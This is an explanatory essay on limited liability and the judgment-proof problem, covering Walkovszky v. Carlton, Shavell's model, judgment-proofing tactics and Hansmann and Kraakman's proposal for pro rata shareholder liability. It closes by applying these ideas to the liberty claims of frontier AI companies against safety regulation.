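# Limited Liability, Catastrophic Risk and the Liberty Claims of AI Companies

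## Limited liability and the victims it leaves unpaid

Limited liability is the rule that a company's shareholders are not personally liable for the company's debts. A shareholder can lose only what she invested. The rule covers debts of every kind, including the damages a company owes to a stranger it has injured, and nearly every country has some version of it. Defenders value it because it lets people invest in businesses they do not run without risking the rest of their savings. Critics object that it can leave the injured stranger unpaid. Verstein (2024), in *Incorporating Responsibility*, calls it perhaps the most controversial doctrine in corporate law.

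### A taxi accident in New York

American law students usually learn about the problem through the case of John Walkovszky, a pedestrian whom a New York taxi ran down and severely injured in the early 1960s. The taxi belonged to the Seon Cab Corporation, which owned two cabs. According to Walkovszky's complaint, William Carlton held shares in Seon and nine other companies, each with two cabs, and the ten companies shared their financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garage. Each cab apparently carried only $10,000 of insurance, the minimum New York required. Walkovszky sued the driver, all ten companies and Carlton.

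In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), the New York Court of Appeals ruled five to two that the allegations in Walkovszky's complaint, even if true, were not sufficient grounds for making Carlton pay. Carlton had asked for the claim against him to be dismissed at the outset, so no court had yet heard evidence.

The majority said it was rather common to split a taxi fleet among many small companies. Carlton had ten, while the owners in *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958), a trial-level decision of the New York Supreme Court, had formed 150. The judge inferred that they meant to limit what any accident could cost them to a small bond and the two taxis, worth $2,300 each, of whichever company was involved.

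Walkovszky sued in tort. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligent injury, for which the victim can sue for damages without having had a contract with the defendant. In most accident cases the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. For a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, courts apply strict liability, and the defendant pays for the harm even if no one was careless. Walkovszky alleged that the driver was negligent, and New York law made the cab's owner liable for the driver's negligence. Limited liability determines whose money can go towards the damages a company owes, not whether the company owes them.

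Suppose a jury had awarded Walkovszky $100,000. The insurer pays $10,000. Apart from its medallions, the city's licences to run a taxi, Seon's only assets are its two cabs. These were apparently mortgaged, so say selling them raises $5,000 after the lender takes its share. The medallions were worth much more, but city law seems to have put them out of creditors' reach. Walkovszky bears the remaining $85,000, which is the residual loss, the part of a harm left over after the firm's assets and insurance are used up. Lawyers call a firm like Seon judgment-proof because it lacks the assets and insurance to pay the damages a court may order. Shareholders keep any profits Seon had already paid them, unless Walkovszky can show that the payments were wrongful.

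Limited liability protected Carlton only as a shareholder. The driver was still liable for his own negligence, and Carlton would have been too if he had been driving. Carney's (1998) survey of the legal and economic literature, *Limited Liability*, describes a similar rule for managers, who are generally not liable for what their subordinates do unless they take an active part in it.

### Separate from its owners, in two senses

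A company is a separate person in law. It owns property, makes contracts and owes debts in its own name. Seon owned the cab, so Seon owed the damages, but it does not follow that Carlton owed nothing. Pargendler (2024) calls that inference a fallacy of equivocation. "Separate" can mean distinct, in that the company has rights and duties of its own, or insulated, in that its shareholders do not have to answer for those duties. Legal personality makes a company distinct from its shareholders, but lawmakers have differed over time on whether it also insulates them. Until 1931, for instance, California's constitution made each shareholder liable for a proportionate share of the company's debts.

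Courts sometimes make an exception to limited liability and hold shareholders liable for a company's debts. This is called veil piercing, and Walkovszky was asking for it. Judge Fuld, writing for the majority, accepted that courts will do this "to prevent fraud or to achieve equity", but read the power narrowly. If the ten companies were really one business, he reasoned, the whole business should pay, which would make the other nine companies liable but not Carlton, their shareholder. Carlton would be personally liable only if the companies were dummies and he was really trading on his own account. Moving his own money in and out of them as it suited him would be a sign of that, but thin assets and minimum insurance would not. If they were enough, Fuld reasoned, the thousands of drivers who each owned a single cab through a company would also lose their protection. He considered it the legislature's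 job to raise the legal minimum of insurance if it was too low.

Judge Keating dissented. He argued that a large fleet with cars on the street 24 hours a day was bound to injure people, and that Carlton had deliberately kept the companies short of capital, and drained out their income, to avoid paying the victims. Keating would have held liable a shareholder who took part in running such a business and gave it too little capital to meet the liabilities certain to arise in its ordinary course. He would still have protected an owner whose business could not afford more insurance, or whose adequate funds later dwindled. Keating drew on the California decision *Minton v. Cavaney*, about a girl who drowned in a public swimming pool. The company that ran the pool had never had any substantial assets, and the California court held that one of the people behind it could be personally liable for its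 debts. The court still reversed the judgment against him because he had not had a chance to contest the company's negligence or the amount of the damages.

The 1966 ruling allowed Walkovszky to amend his complaint, and he now alleged that Carlton and the others were running the fleet in their individual capacities. The New York Appellate Division held by four votes to one in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968) that the amended complaint was adequate. The dissenting judge found only conclusions in the new allegations and no facts to support them. Later that year the New York Court of Appeals agreed with the majority in its own *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968), and added that Walkovszky would still have to prove his allegations at trial.

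So the veil could be pierced even in Carlton's case, but the episode shows why this is hard. The victim has to show how the owner handled the company's money, and most of the evidence is in the owner's files. If the owner keeps clean books and separate bank accounts, a New York court has little basis for piercing the veil, however little money the company has. California's approach favors victims more, since it counts inadequate capital heavily against an owner who takes part in the business. *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability* (Millon, 2007) describes veil piercing as the most heavily litigated issue in corporate law and the doctrine as "notoriously incoherent", with unpredictable results.

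### The lender and the pedestrian

In *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) treat limited liability as the normal condition of people who supply a business with money or goods. They observe that a person who buys $100 of stock risks $100, and so does a person who lends the firm $100 or sells it $100 of goods on credit. If a business buries toxic waste and then cannot pay for the clean-up, the bank that lent it money is not liable for the difference.

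Unlike Walkovszky, a bank has a chance to set terms. Suppose a lender thinks there is a one in ten chance that a taxi company will fail and repay nothing. She can break even on such loans by charging about 11 per cent interest. If she lends $100 to each of ten companies and nine repay $111, she gets back roughly the $1,000 she lent. She can also take a mortgage on the cabs, refuse to lend, or ask the owner to guarantee the loan personally, in which case limited liability does not protect him from that debt. Carney reports general agreement that lenders pass the risk of default back to the firm through the price of credit. Millon is less sure. He thinks lenders misjudge the risk often enough for shareholders to gain something at their expense, though he grants that lenders can ask to be paid for it beforehand.

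Walkovszky could do none of these things. He was an involuntary creditor, someone a firm owes money to because it injured him, not because he agreed to deal with it. He could not charge Carlton's companies for the risk they posed to him, so he had no way to make that risk part of their costs. This is also why economists expect such firms to spend too little on preventing accidents. He also ranked behind the bank for payment, even though the bank could have protected itself. As Hansmann and Kraakman explain in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), American bankruptcy law pays lenders who hold security over a firm's assets before it pays tort victims, who share what is left with the other unsecured creditors.

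### Neighbouring rules

Limited liability is different from a liability shield, a law that relieves a company itself, not only its shareholders, of some liability. If New York had passed a statute capping what any taxi company owes an injured pedestrian at $10,000, a company with millions in the bank would have owed Walkovszky no more than that. Limited liability left Seon's debt at its full size and protected only Seon's owners. Carney's survey accordingly lists other statutory limits on liability separately from the corporate form. A company with limited liability can also lobby for a shield, and an objection to one does not automatically count against the other.

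Company law also protects a company's assets from its owners' personal creditors. If Carlton had failed to pay his own debts, his creditors could have gone after his shares in Seon, but they could not have seized Seon's cabs. Legal scholars call this entity shielding, and some call limited liability "owner shielding" to mark the contrast. Entity shielding does not harm a pedestrian injured by one of the cabs. If anything it helps him, because it preserves the company's assets for the company's own creditors. One can therefore argue against limited liability for torts without arguing against entity shielding.

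### A rule older than the mass tort

Investors have had ways to cap their losses since the Italian merchants of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, but limited liability became the ordinary rule for companies in the nineteenth. In Carney's account, the New England states at first made shareholders liable without limit, then abandoned the rule one by one between 1816 and 1847 as demand for company charters grew and rival states offered better terms. Britain let companies register under a general law from 1844 but kept their members fully liable until it granted limited liability in 1855 and 1856. Some exceptions lasted a long time. From 1865 to 1932, for example, American bank shareholders were liable for an extra sum on top of their investment.

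The British debate was about investors and the people who did business with them. Supporters said that the 1844 law had failed to draw money into new businesses, and the philanthropists among them wanted a safe place for working people's savings. Opponents predicted wild speculation, trouble in getting credit, and fraud. In response to these concerns, Parliament in 1855 required a company to have a minimum amount of capital and to put "Ltd." in its name as a warning. The warning could help a supplier decide whether to deliver on credit, but it did nothing to protect someone hit by a company's cab.

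Hansmann and Kraakman wrote in 1991 that changes in technology, knowledge, liability rules and court procedure had "for the first time" raised the prospect of tort claims larger than the net worth of even very large corporations. They had in mind oil spills, toxic releases, hazardous products and workplace carcinogens, and they proposed making shareholders pay their share of whatever the company could not. Legislators have not adopted the proposal and have instead created new kinds of business with limited liability. The dispute continues, and LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, calls limited liability for torts "a costly economic mistake".

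### The argument about AI companies

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are businesses with limited liability. They may also object to safety rules by making a liberty claim, which is a claim that one may act without interference unless the state gives a strong enough justification. A critic can use the position of people like Walkovszky to challenge this claim in five steps.

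1. Limited liability caps what the victims of a company can recover, while the company's owners keep the gains from the activity that injured them.
2. The victims never agreed to this arrangement.
3. Frontier AI development carries a risk of harm far larger than the developers' assets.
4. Relief from the cost of that harm is a benefit that the law confers on the owners at other people's expense.
5. Whoever receives such relief has a weaker liberty claim against rules that limit the risk.

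The first two steps restate the difference between the pedestrian and the bank, and apply to a taxi company as much as to an AI company. The step about AI is the factual claim that the harm could exceed what the developer and its insurers could pay. Below that amount, the company pays in full, so its shareholders' protection makes no difference to the victim. The critic has in mind disasters such as an epidemic that someone started with a model's help, not ordinary lawsuits.

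Calling the relief a benefit at others' expense adds a judgement about who should bear the loss. Someone who thinks shareholders never owed the residual loss will not agree that the law has relieved them of anything. The majority and the dissent in *Walkovszky* both called doing business through a company a "privilege", a description that Carney disputes on historical grounds. The last step is a moral principle that neither tort law nor the economics of accidents can supply: if two parties run the same risk, but one could lose everything she owns and the other only a stake fixed in advance, with strangers bearing the rest, the second has less standing to tell the state not to interfere.

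If all five steps hold, AI companies cannot claim full liberty against safety regulation. They could still object that a particular rule is useless or costs too much, and the state would still owe them reasons for it. But it would not have to meet as high a standard of justification as it would for someone who answers for all the harm she does.

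## Why firms that cannot pay take too little care

Walkovszky's lawsuit was about who should pay for a past accident, but economists are at least as interested in future ones. A company cannot lose more than it has, so once the possible damages exceed its assets, it has no financial reason to care how large the excess is. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) turned this observation into a model that later writers still use. In its simplest example, a person with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability exactly as he would a $30,000 one.

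### The company's sum and society's

Suppose a company runs an industrial process that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that would do $100bn of harm. The company has $10bn in assets and no insurance. For $300m a year it could take precautions that would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent, and nobody else can reduce the risk.

In Shavell's model, society wants to keep the following total as low as possible:

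x + p(x)L

Here x is what the company spends on care in a year, p(x) is the probability of an accident in that year, and L is the size of the harm if an accident happens. As x rises, p(x) falls, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The expected harm is p(x) times L, which is the average harm per year over a very long time.

Under strict liability the company would owe the whole of L, but it can pay only up to the value of its assets, A. A company that looks only at its own costs will therefore minimize a different total:

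x + p(x)A

Replacing L with A is the only change. For the company in the example, the yearly figures are as follows.

| $ million a year | Without the precautions | With the precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precautions | 0 | 300 |
| Expected harm | 1,000 | 500 |
| **Total cost to society** | **1,000** | **800** |
| Damages the company expects to pay | 100 | 50 |
| **Total cost to the company** | **100** | **350** |

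The precautions cost $300m and prevent $500m of expected harm, so society should want them. But they reduce the damages the company expects to pay by only $50m, so it doesn't take them. Its managers can make this decision even if they know the risk exactly.

Because the company's assets are a tenth of the possible harm, it will buy a precaution only if each dollar prevents at least ten dollars of expected harm. It would still pay $20m for a measure that halved the risk, but it would not pay more than $100m a year to eliminate it. In Shavell's model, a company under strict liability takes more care the more assets it has, and takes none if it has very few.

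The model includes only damages, but companies have other reasons to be careful, such as keeping their customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, a study of insurance for frontier AI developers, expects this market pressure to help when a product harms its buyers, but to be too weak when a catastrophic accident harms outsiders.

### How rich the company would have to be

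Under strict liability, the precautions cut the company's annual chance of losing its assets by half a percentage point, so on average they save it 0.5 per cent of its assets each year. That saving covers their $300m cost only if the company has at least $60bn. This threshold is below $100bn only because the precautions cost much less than the harm they are expected to prevent. If they cost $490m, they would still be worthwhile for society, but the company would need $98bn before it had reason to take them.

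Negligence law gives a company a stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does, because a company that has taken due care owes nothing. If the courts treat the precautions as due care, taking them removes the company's whole 1 per cent chance of having to pay, and the saving reaches $300m a year when the company has $30bn. A company with between $30bn and $60bn therefore takes the precautions under negligence but not under strict liability. Shavell proves more generally that firms need fewer assets to take proper care under negligence than under strict liability. His proof assumes that courts set the right standard of care and can tell whether a firm has met it. A company with $10bn ignores the precautions under either rule, because even complete freedom from liability would save it only $100m a year.

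### Businesses that do more harm than good

The example so far assumes that the company runs its process, but the company also has to decide whether to run it at all. Suppose the process earns an operating profit of $400m a year, before any precautions or damages. The owner expects the company to pay $100m in damages, which leaves a gain of $300m. But the full expected harm is $1bn, so running the process creates a net loss to society of $600m.

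This assumes that the profit measures all the good the process does. If customers also gained $600m a year beyond what they paid, society would break even. Without a gain of that kind, the process should not run, because even with the precautions it would cost society $800m a year and bring in only $400m.

Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100m that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Under strict liability, a company with more assets would give up a business like this of its own accord. In the worked example that happens above $40bn, where 1 per cent of the assets exceeds the whole profit. (The $60bn figure matters for a more profitable process, one that earns over $800m a year and is worth running with the precautions in place.)

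Negligence works badly for this second decision. A company with more than $30bn would take the precautions, owe nothing for the disasters that still happened, and keep $100m a year while society lost $400m. Shavell points out that negligence has this defect even when firms can pay in full, and that safety regulation has it too, because a firm that follows the rules does not pay for the harm it still causes.

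### Why such a company buys little insurance

Insurance could give the company enough money to pay its victims. At a 1 per cent risk, a fair premium for $100bn of cover is $1bn a year. But without insurance the company expects to lose only $100m a year, so nine-tenths of the premium would cover harm that the victims would otherwise bear.

A smaller policy is no more attractive to the owner. If the company bought $20bn of cover and the disaster happened, the victims would take that and the company's own $10bn, and still be owed $70bn. The owner would lose her whole stake, as she would without the policy. Cover starts to protect her stake only beyond roughly the first $90bn.

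Shavell finds that people who dislike risk buy no liability insurance if their assets are below a certain level, even though they might pay extra to protect what they have. He also finds that people who care only about the average outcome never buy it when the possible harm exceeds their assets. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that a parent company will often care only about the average outcome, because it has many other businesses or because its shareholders have spread their money across many firms.

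If the company did buy full cover, it would pay for the whole expected harm through its premium, so it would give up the process. The effect on care is less certain. Shavell expects insurers to reward precautions they can easily check, such as a safety device. But they may be unable to tell how well a nuclear utility trains its operators. A fully insured utility could then be less careful than an uninsured one, which risks losing its own assets.

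Real firms do buy liability insurance. LoPucki argues in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that even a judgment-proof firm might buy it because its customers or lenders insist, because it wants to avoid bankruptcy or bad publicity, or because its managers feel they ought to. But the amounts are often small. LoPucki cites figures that Hansmann and Kraakman got from an interview, covering some 350,000 policies that the insurer Aetna had written for businesses outside the Fortune 500 as of 1990. A third had limits of about $300,000 per accident, a third about $500,000 and a third about $1m, and only one firm in ten had bought extra cover.

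### How owners keep assets out of reach

Owners have some control over how much their company has to lose. LoPucki compares liability to a poker game in which a player can win just as much without putting any chips in the pot.

Secured borrowing is the most common method in his account. Suppose the owner of the $10bn company puts in only $2bn and borrows the other $8bn against the company's assets. After a disaster the lender collects first, which leaves only $2bn for the victims. The damages she expects the company to pay fall from $100m a year to $20m. If the $8bn she has kept elsewhere earns as much as the loan costs her, she is now $380m ahead each year instead of $300m. The precautions would now save her $10m instead of $50m.

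LoPucki traces the spread of this kind of borrowing to the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states widely adopted in the 1960s. The code made it much easier to pledge business property. Before then, most bankruptcy liquidations paid something to unsecured creditors, including any tort victims. By 1976 only 20 per cent did, and by 1991–92 only 5 per cent.

One objection is that owners gain nothing from this, because a bankruptcy large enough to wipe out the victims' claims usually wipes out the shares too. Stephen Presser, a law professor, argued that nobody invests in order to lose the investment. LoPucki replies that owners benefit before the bankruptcy. In the example, the extra $80m a year raises the value of the shares from the start, and the owner can sell them before anything goes wrong.

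Dividends also keep assets low. If the company retained its $400m annual profit, its assets would grow from $10bn to $14bn in ten years, but they stay at $10bn if it pays the profit out. Victims can sometimes challenge payments that left a company with too little capital, but LoPucki considers this remedy much weaker than veil piercing.

An owner can also divide the business among several companies. LoPucki imagines a manufacturer, Operations, that sells goods on credit and transfers its customers' unpaid bills to a subsidiary, Finance. Finance borrows from a bank to pay for them, and Operations passes the cash it does not need to its shareholders. Someone injured by the goods can seize Operations' shares in Finance, but the bank, as Finance's creditor, is paid before Finance's shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman report that the tobacco company Philip Morris set up a holding company to insulate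 each of its businesses from the liabilities of the others, and that after the Exxon Valdez spill, Shell planned to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. Carlton's two-cab companies had the same effect on a smaller scale.

Some owners can close their company before the victims know they have been hurt. American states commonly allow claims against former shareholders for three to five years after a company dissolves, and some toxic products take longer than that to make people ill. Hansmann and Kraakman note that the owner of such a business may be able to ignore these later claims entirely. To do so, she usually has to sell the assets piecemeal, because a buyer who takes over the whole business may take over its liabilities too.

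LoPucki predicted that computers would make record-keeping so cheap that these methods would spread to nearly everyone, and that liability would then "die". He accepted that few of the largest companies had gone that far. Lenders to highly creditworthy firms rarely ask for security. Managers dislike bankruptcy because they lose their jobs, and LoPucki and a colleague found that 95 per cent of the chief executives in their study of large failures had gone by the time the court confirmed a reorganization plan. LoPucki also estimated that an average large company would save only about $5m a year. Custom is a further restraint. White, who replied in *Corporate judgment proofing*, had told LoPucki that a surgeon who moved all his assets abroad and carried no insurance would probably not be allowed to operate. Schwarcz (1999), in *Judgment proofing*, accepted that some firms would make themselves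 judgment-proof but thought liability was unlikely to die as a result.

The critics seem to be right about ordinary lawsuits against large firms, but their reply is less reassuring where the possible harm is enormous. An average saving of $5m may not be worth a manager's trouble, but the owner in the example gains $80m a year from one change in how she finances the company. Even before that change, her company could pay only a tenth of the harm.

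Lawmakers could require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell objects that this shuts out firms that could afford to pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. A chemical plant's expected harm might be only $100,000, but a rule requiring $2m in assets would exclude an operator willing to pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again weighs this drawback against the better decisions such rules can produce.

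### When the victims help pay for the precautions

Shavell's model treats care as effort that costs no money, like paying attention while driving, so taking care leaves the injurer's assets untouched. But most of a company's precautions cost money. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that when care costs money, a company in danger of bankruptcy may take too little care or too much under strict liability. Money spent on safety is money that victims can no longer collect. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) shows that each extra dollar of care therefore costs the company only 1 − p(x) dollars, because with probability p(x) it would have lost that dollar to its victims anyway.

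When accidents are likely, this discount can be large enough to cause overspending. Suppose a firm with $10m has a 60 per cent chance of causing $12m of harm and could cut that chance to 40 per cent by spending $3m. The measure prevents only $2.4m of expected harm, so it is not worth the money. But the firm can lose only its $10m, so its expected loss is $6m if it does nothing. If it spends the $3m, it has a 40 per cent chance of losing the remaining $7m, for a total expected cost of $5.8m, so it buys the measure.

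The discount almost disappears when disasters are rare. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent or less, a dollar spent on care costs the company at least 99 cents, and the assets it needs before it will take the $300m precautions under strict liability fall only from $60bn to $59.7bn. Shavell included this effect in a 1983 draft but dropped it as unimportant.

There is some dispute about how costly care affects Shavell's comparison of the two liability rules. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* concludes that when care is costly, firms take more of it under strict liability than under negligence. But the extra care can be excessive, as with the small firm, and Miceli and Segerson find that negligence still leads to the right amount over a wider range of assets than strict liability does. Shavell's ranking clearly holds for the $300m precautions, since the figure under negligence is still $30bn.

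### Two reasons for being unable to pay

A driver with $5,000 in savings who knocks down a pedestrian is also judgment-proof, and his incentive to take care is weak for the same reason as the $10bn company's. Abolishing limited liability would not strengthen it, because no company is involved. Shavell's model has no shareholders either. Limited liability makes it possible for a company to be unable to pay even when its owners are rich.

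The $10bn company would leave $90bn of the loss unpaid. If its owners have no other wealth, limited liability makes no difference, because the victims could not have collected more from them. If it belongs to a parent company with another $200bn, limited liability is the only reason the victims cannot collect the remaining $90bn. Hansmann and Kraakman make the general point that unlimited liability only moves the limit on what victims can collect back to the owner's own bankruptcy.

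Suppose the owners have $50bn elsewhere. If they were liable for the company's torts, $60bn would be at stake. That is just enough to make the precautions worth their cost under strict liability, and owners earning only $400m a year from the business would give it up. Making owners liable would therefore prevent harm, even though the victims of a disaster would still be $40bn short. A critic can blame limited liability for the $50bn the owners could have paid, but not for the other $40bn, which would go unpaid even if the same people ran the same process without a company.

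## Hansmann and Kraakman's case for unlimited shareholder liability in tort

In that last example, limited liability kept $50bn of the owners' money away from the victims. Hansmann and Kraakman, who taught law at Yale and Harvard, proposed in 1991 that victims should be able to collect such money. Each shareholder would owe a share of whatever tort damages the company could not pay, in proportion to their holding. Hansmann and Kraakman claimed that the usual arguments for limited liability in tort are weak, and that its defenders now have to produce better ones. They did not claim to have proved that their rule is better, because that depends on facts that nobody had measured.

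Hansmann and Kraakman asked whether shareholders or victims can prevent an injury or insure against it more cheaply, whereas most earlier writers had started from what companies need to raise money. Sometimes the victims can, and then courts should reduce or refuse damages. But limited liability leaves victims with whatever loss the company's assets don't cover in every case, even when the company has dumped toxic waste on purpose.

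Hansmann and Kraakman argue that if courts award too much, lawmakers and judges should correct the awards. Some defenders of limited liability value it as a limit on such awards, but a cap that depends on how much money the owners chose to put into the company is too crude for this job, and it rewards owners for putting in less.

### A share of the loss for every share of the company

Hansmann and Kraakman give an example based loosely on the lawsuits over a fire at the Dupont Plaza Hotel in San Juan. A wealthy investor owns 5 per cent of a hotel company, and two hoteliers with almost no money own the other 95 per cent. A fire causes damages that exceed the company's assets by $200m. Under joint and several liability, the victims can demand the whole $200m from any shareholder, so they will demand it from the investor. Under pro rata liability, she owes only 5 per cent of it, or $10m.

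The hoteliers cannot pay their $190m, so under the pro rata rule the victims never receive it. Joint and several liability also gives the investor a strong reason to find out, before any fire, how dangerous the hotel is and how much insurance it has. The pro rata rule even lets a rich and a poor shareholder profit together from a business that does more harm than good. The rich one might put up 40 per cent of the money and take 50 per cent of the shares. The victims will bear her partner's half of any excess damages, and her extra shares are partly her portion of what the partner saves by not paying.

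Hansmann and Kraakman found it hard to choose between pro rata liability and joint and several liability for companies with only a few owners. They settled on pro rata liability because they wanted one rule for all companies and thought joint and several liability would be very costly for publicly traded ones.

### Would the stock market still work?

Easterbrook and Fischel had defended limited liability in 1985 largely by describing what would happen to shareholders without it. Under joint and several liability, a shareholder with a few hundred dollars of stock could owe billions. She would want to know how rich the other shareholders were, because victims would be less likely to pursue her if others were richer. Tracking the wealth of thousands of strangers would be expensive, and she would have to start again whenever shares changed hands.

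She would also hold shares in fewer companies. Easterbrook and Fischel took this point from the law professor Henry Manne, who argued that the large company with many small shareholders could not exist without limited liability. If a single share put everything she owned at risk, a wealthy person would buy into a few firms and watch them closely instead of diversifying, the ordinary practice of spreading money over many companies so that no one failure does much damage. Share prices would also become a poor guide to a company's prospects, because the same share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, who has little to lose.

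Pro rata liability removes most of these difficulties. Someone who owns a millionth of a company owes a millionth of the excess damages, however rich or poor the other shareholders are, so she has no reason to investigate them. The expected cost of a share is also the same for everyone, except the few people whom the bill would bankrupt. Each share does carry more risk than under limited liability, so an investor would need to hold shares in more companies to spread it, or buy into a mutual fund that does this for her. LoPucki, a critic of limited liability, thinks Easterbrook and Fischel were persuasive about joint and several liability, but that the pro rata rule solved both the diversification and monitoring problems.

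Dangerous companies would still find it more expensive to raise money. Hansmann and Kraakman say this is the purpose of the rule, because share prices should reflect the harm a company is expected to do. They concede that buying a large stake in a risky company would become less attractive, so fewer investors would hold enough shares to monitor the managers or replace them. They think this drawback would be small.

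Another objection is that the rule might not change what large companies do, since their shareholders do not run them. Hansmann and Kraakman answer that managers have to care about the share price, which would fall if they took risks with other people's lives. They also give the example of a company with $2bn in assets that does $3bn of damage. If its shareholders should escape the last $1bn because they could not control the managers, they should escape the first $2bn for the same reason, since they bear that loss too when the company pays and their shares become worthless. That would mean abolishing tort liability for public companies altogether, which hardly anyone wants.

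This is a good answer to the claim that shareholders are innocent bystanders. It is less convincing as a prediction about managers, for a reason Hansmann and Kraakman recognise. A manager who mainly wants the firm to grow may fear its bankruptcy but not care what happens to the shareholders afterwards, so the last $1bn of liability would not deter him as the first $2bn does. They call this view of managers defensible but think most of the evidence is against it. Even if it were right, they say, unlimited liability would make investors less willing to fund such managers in hazardous industries.

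### Which shareholders pay

Shares in a public company change hands every day, so an unlimited liability rule needs a date that determines which shareholders are liable. If that is the date of the accident, shareholders can't easily escape liability by selling, but some harms have no single date. Asbestos injures people over ten or twenty years, and a court would have to divide the damages among everyone who had owned shares in that time, however briefly. The date of the judgment is simple to apply, but by then shareholders could have sold or given their shares to people with no money. The date on which victims file their claims falls between the accident and the judgment, but after a sudden disaster such as the gas leak at Bhopal in India, shareholders could still sell in the days before anyone filed.

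Hansmann and Kraakman therefore propose that liability should attach to whoever owns the shares at the earliest of three moments:

- when the victims file their claims;
- when the managers first learn that such claims are very likely;
- when the company dissolves without a successor that has agreed to take on its liabilities.

Managers could announce the date, and they would have a reason to do so quickly, because hardly anyone would want to buy the shares until investors knew it. If they delayed, the victims could ask a court to set the date, and the court should choose the earliest plausible day. Anyone who bought shares after that date would owe nothing for those claims, so trading could go on as usual. Because of the third moment, an owner would still be liable if she closed her company before its victims knew they were ill.

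The rule lets some shareholders escape liability. A shareholder can profit from a hidden hazard for years and sell before the managers know that claims are likely, leaving the buyer liable. Hansmann and Kraakman accept this because otherwise no former shareholder could be sure of being free of liability.

It also divides the company's owners, because after the liability date the old shareholders owe the damages but new ones may control the company. The new shareholders could spend its assets or reject a sensible settlement at the old ones' expense. Hansmann and Kraakman would give managers a duty to prevent this. Managers could meet it by buying retroactive insurance, which covers liability for an event that has already happened. The best-known example is the policy bought after a fire at an MGM hotel.

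### Collecting from thousands of people

David Leebron, another law professor, did more than anyone to show why pro rata liability would do little harm to the stock market, but he still wanted to keep limited liability for public companies. He expected that collecting each shareholder's portion would almost always cost more than it was worth, so investors would largely ignore the threat. He would have abolished limited liability only for parent companies, as shareholders of their subsidiaries.

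Hansmann and Kraakman complain that Leebron states this without explaining it. They think collection would be fairly routine. A bankruptcy trustee, the official who recovers money owed to a failed company, already collects unpaid bills from hundreds or thousands of its customers. A shareholder could dispute almost nothing except whether she owned the shares on the liability date, and if she contested the bill and lost, the court would add the cost of pursuing her. Institutions held about 45 per cent of American shares at the time, so much of the money would come from a limited number of large payers. Insurers might also sell small investors cover for their whole portfolio. Some people would never pay, but the rule would still work if the trustee could collect from most shareholders, including the largest.

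Shareholders must also be able to afford the liability. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a small investor with a portfolio of $100,000, including $5,000 in the company that causes the disaster. They assume that even a catastrophic judgment would rarely be more than five times a public company's value. At that limit, she would lose $25,000, a quarter of her portfolio. (If that sum does not already include the $5,000 she paid for the shares, she would lose $30,000.) A large institution with 0.2 per cent of its money in the company would lose about 1 per cent. They compare such losses to ordinary market fluctuations.

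The factor of five is a guess, based partly on Hansmann and Kraakman's expectation that courts would hold damages down when individual shareholders had to pay. The company in the earlier example had $10bn in assets and could do $100bn of harm, so the excess was nine times its value. The same investor would owe $45,000 on top of her lost stake, which would be painful, but she could pay it. If the excess were a hundred times the company's value, she would owe $500,000 and go bankrupt. Shareholders can absorb a large loss by spreading it among themselves only if the harm is a modest multiple of the company's value.

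### Lenders, suppliers and customers

The proposal keeps limited liability for contract claims because lenders and suppliers, unlike a pedestrian injured by the company, can set terms that account for the risk of not being paid. Hansmann and Kraakman think the parties should be free to divide that risk as they like.

Some victims, such as customers and employees, had a contract with the company before it hurt them. Hansmann and Kraakman would ask whether people in that position could have judged the danger beforehand and declined to deal with the company. If so, the claim would count as contractual and limited liability would protect the shareholders, who would otherwise be liable. Courts already draw a similar line when they decide whether a warranty waiver binds a customer, so this test would require little new law.

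Hansmann and Kraakman would pay all of a company's contract creditors before its tort victims, whereas present law puts only secured lenders first. They reason that lenders and suppliers are bad at judging the risk of accidents, and that under unlimited liability the victims could turn to the shareholders. A lender better placed to bear the risk could agree to be paid after the victims in return for a higher interest rate.

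This order of payment leaves the victims with less whenever the shareholders can't cover the full shortfall. Suppose the $10bn company owes $8bn to unsecured suppliers, and its shareholders have $50bn of their own. After a $100bn disaster, the suppliers take their $8bn, and the victims get the company's remaining $2bn plus the shareholders' $50bn, a total of $52bn. If the victims had been paid first, they would have received $60bn.

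### Owners with nothing to lose

Hansmann and Kraakman considered evasion of liability a more serious problem than any effect on the stock market. Owners could hide their wealth, for example by passing it to relatives. They could also sell a dangerous company to what Hansmann and Kraakman call a high roller, a buyer who has little else to lose and borrows most of the price. A large company could break up its operations and sell them piece by piece. An oil company with 100 tankers might sell them to 100 high rollers and then hire the buyers to carry its oil.

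This had already begun when Hansmann and Kraakman wrote. They quote a 1990 *Wall Street Journal* report about Kyle McAlister, a Texas oil trader who offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and to take on the liability if it spilled, for at least 20 cents a barrel. To keep his assets away from American courts, he was prepared to sell up and move to Switzerland with his wife and three children.

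Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that there are many people like McAlister. A high roller has to be rich enough for banks to lend to him, but not so rich that he has much else to lose. He also has to be able to run the business, willing to go bankrupt, and comfortable owning a firm designed to leave its victims unpaid. A chemical plant is poor collateral because its equipment is of little use to anyone else, so he would have to put in a lot of his own money. Tankers, trucks and hotels are easier to borrow against, but they are also fairly standard, which makes them easier for the government to regulate directly. In blatant cases, a court could treat the loan as if it were shares and make the lender pay part of the damages.

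Hansmann and Kraakman point out that evasion through subsidiaries is already common and cheap. Under their rule, a parent company would have to give up ownership of its riskiest work to evade liability, which costs much more. They admit that any remaining evasion could be worse for the public, since dangerous businesses might end up with the people least fit to run them.

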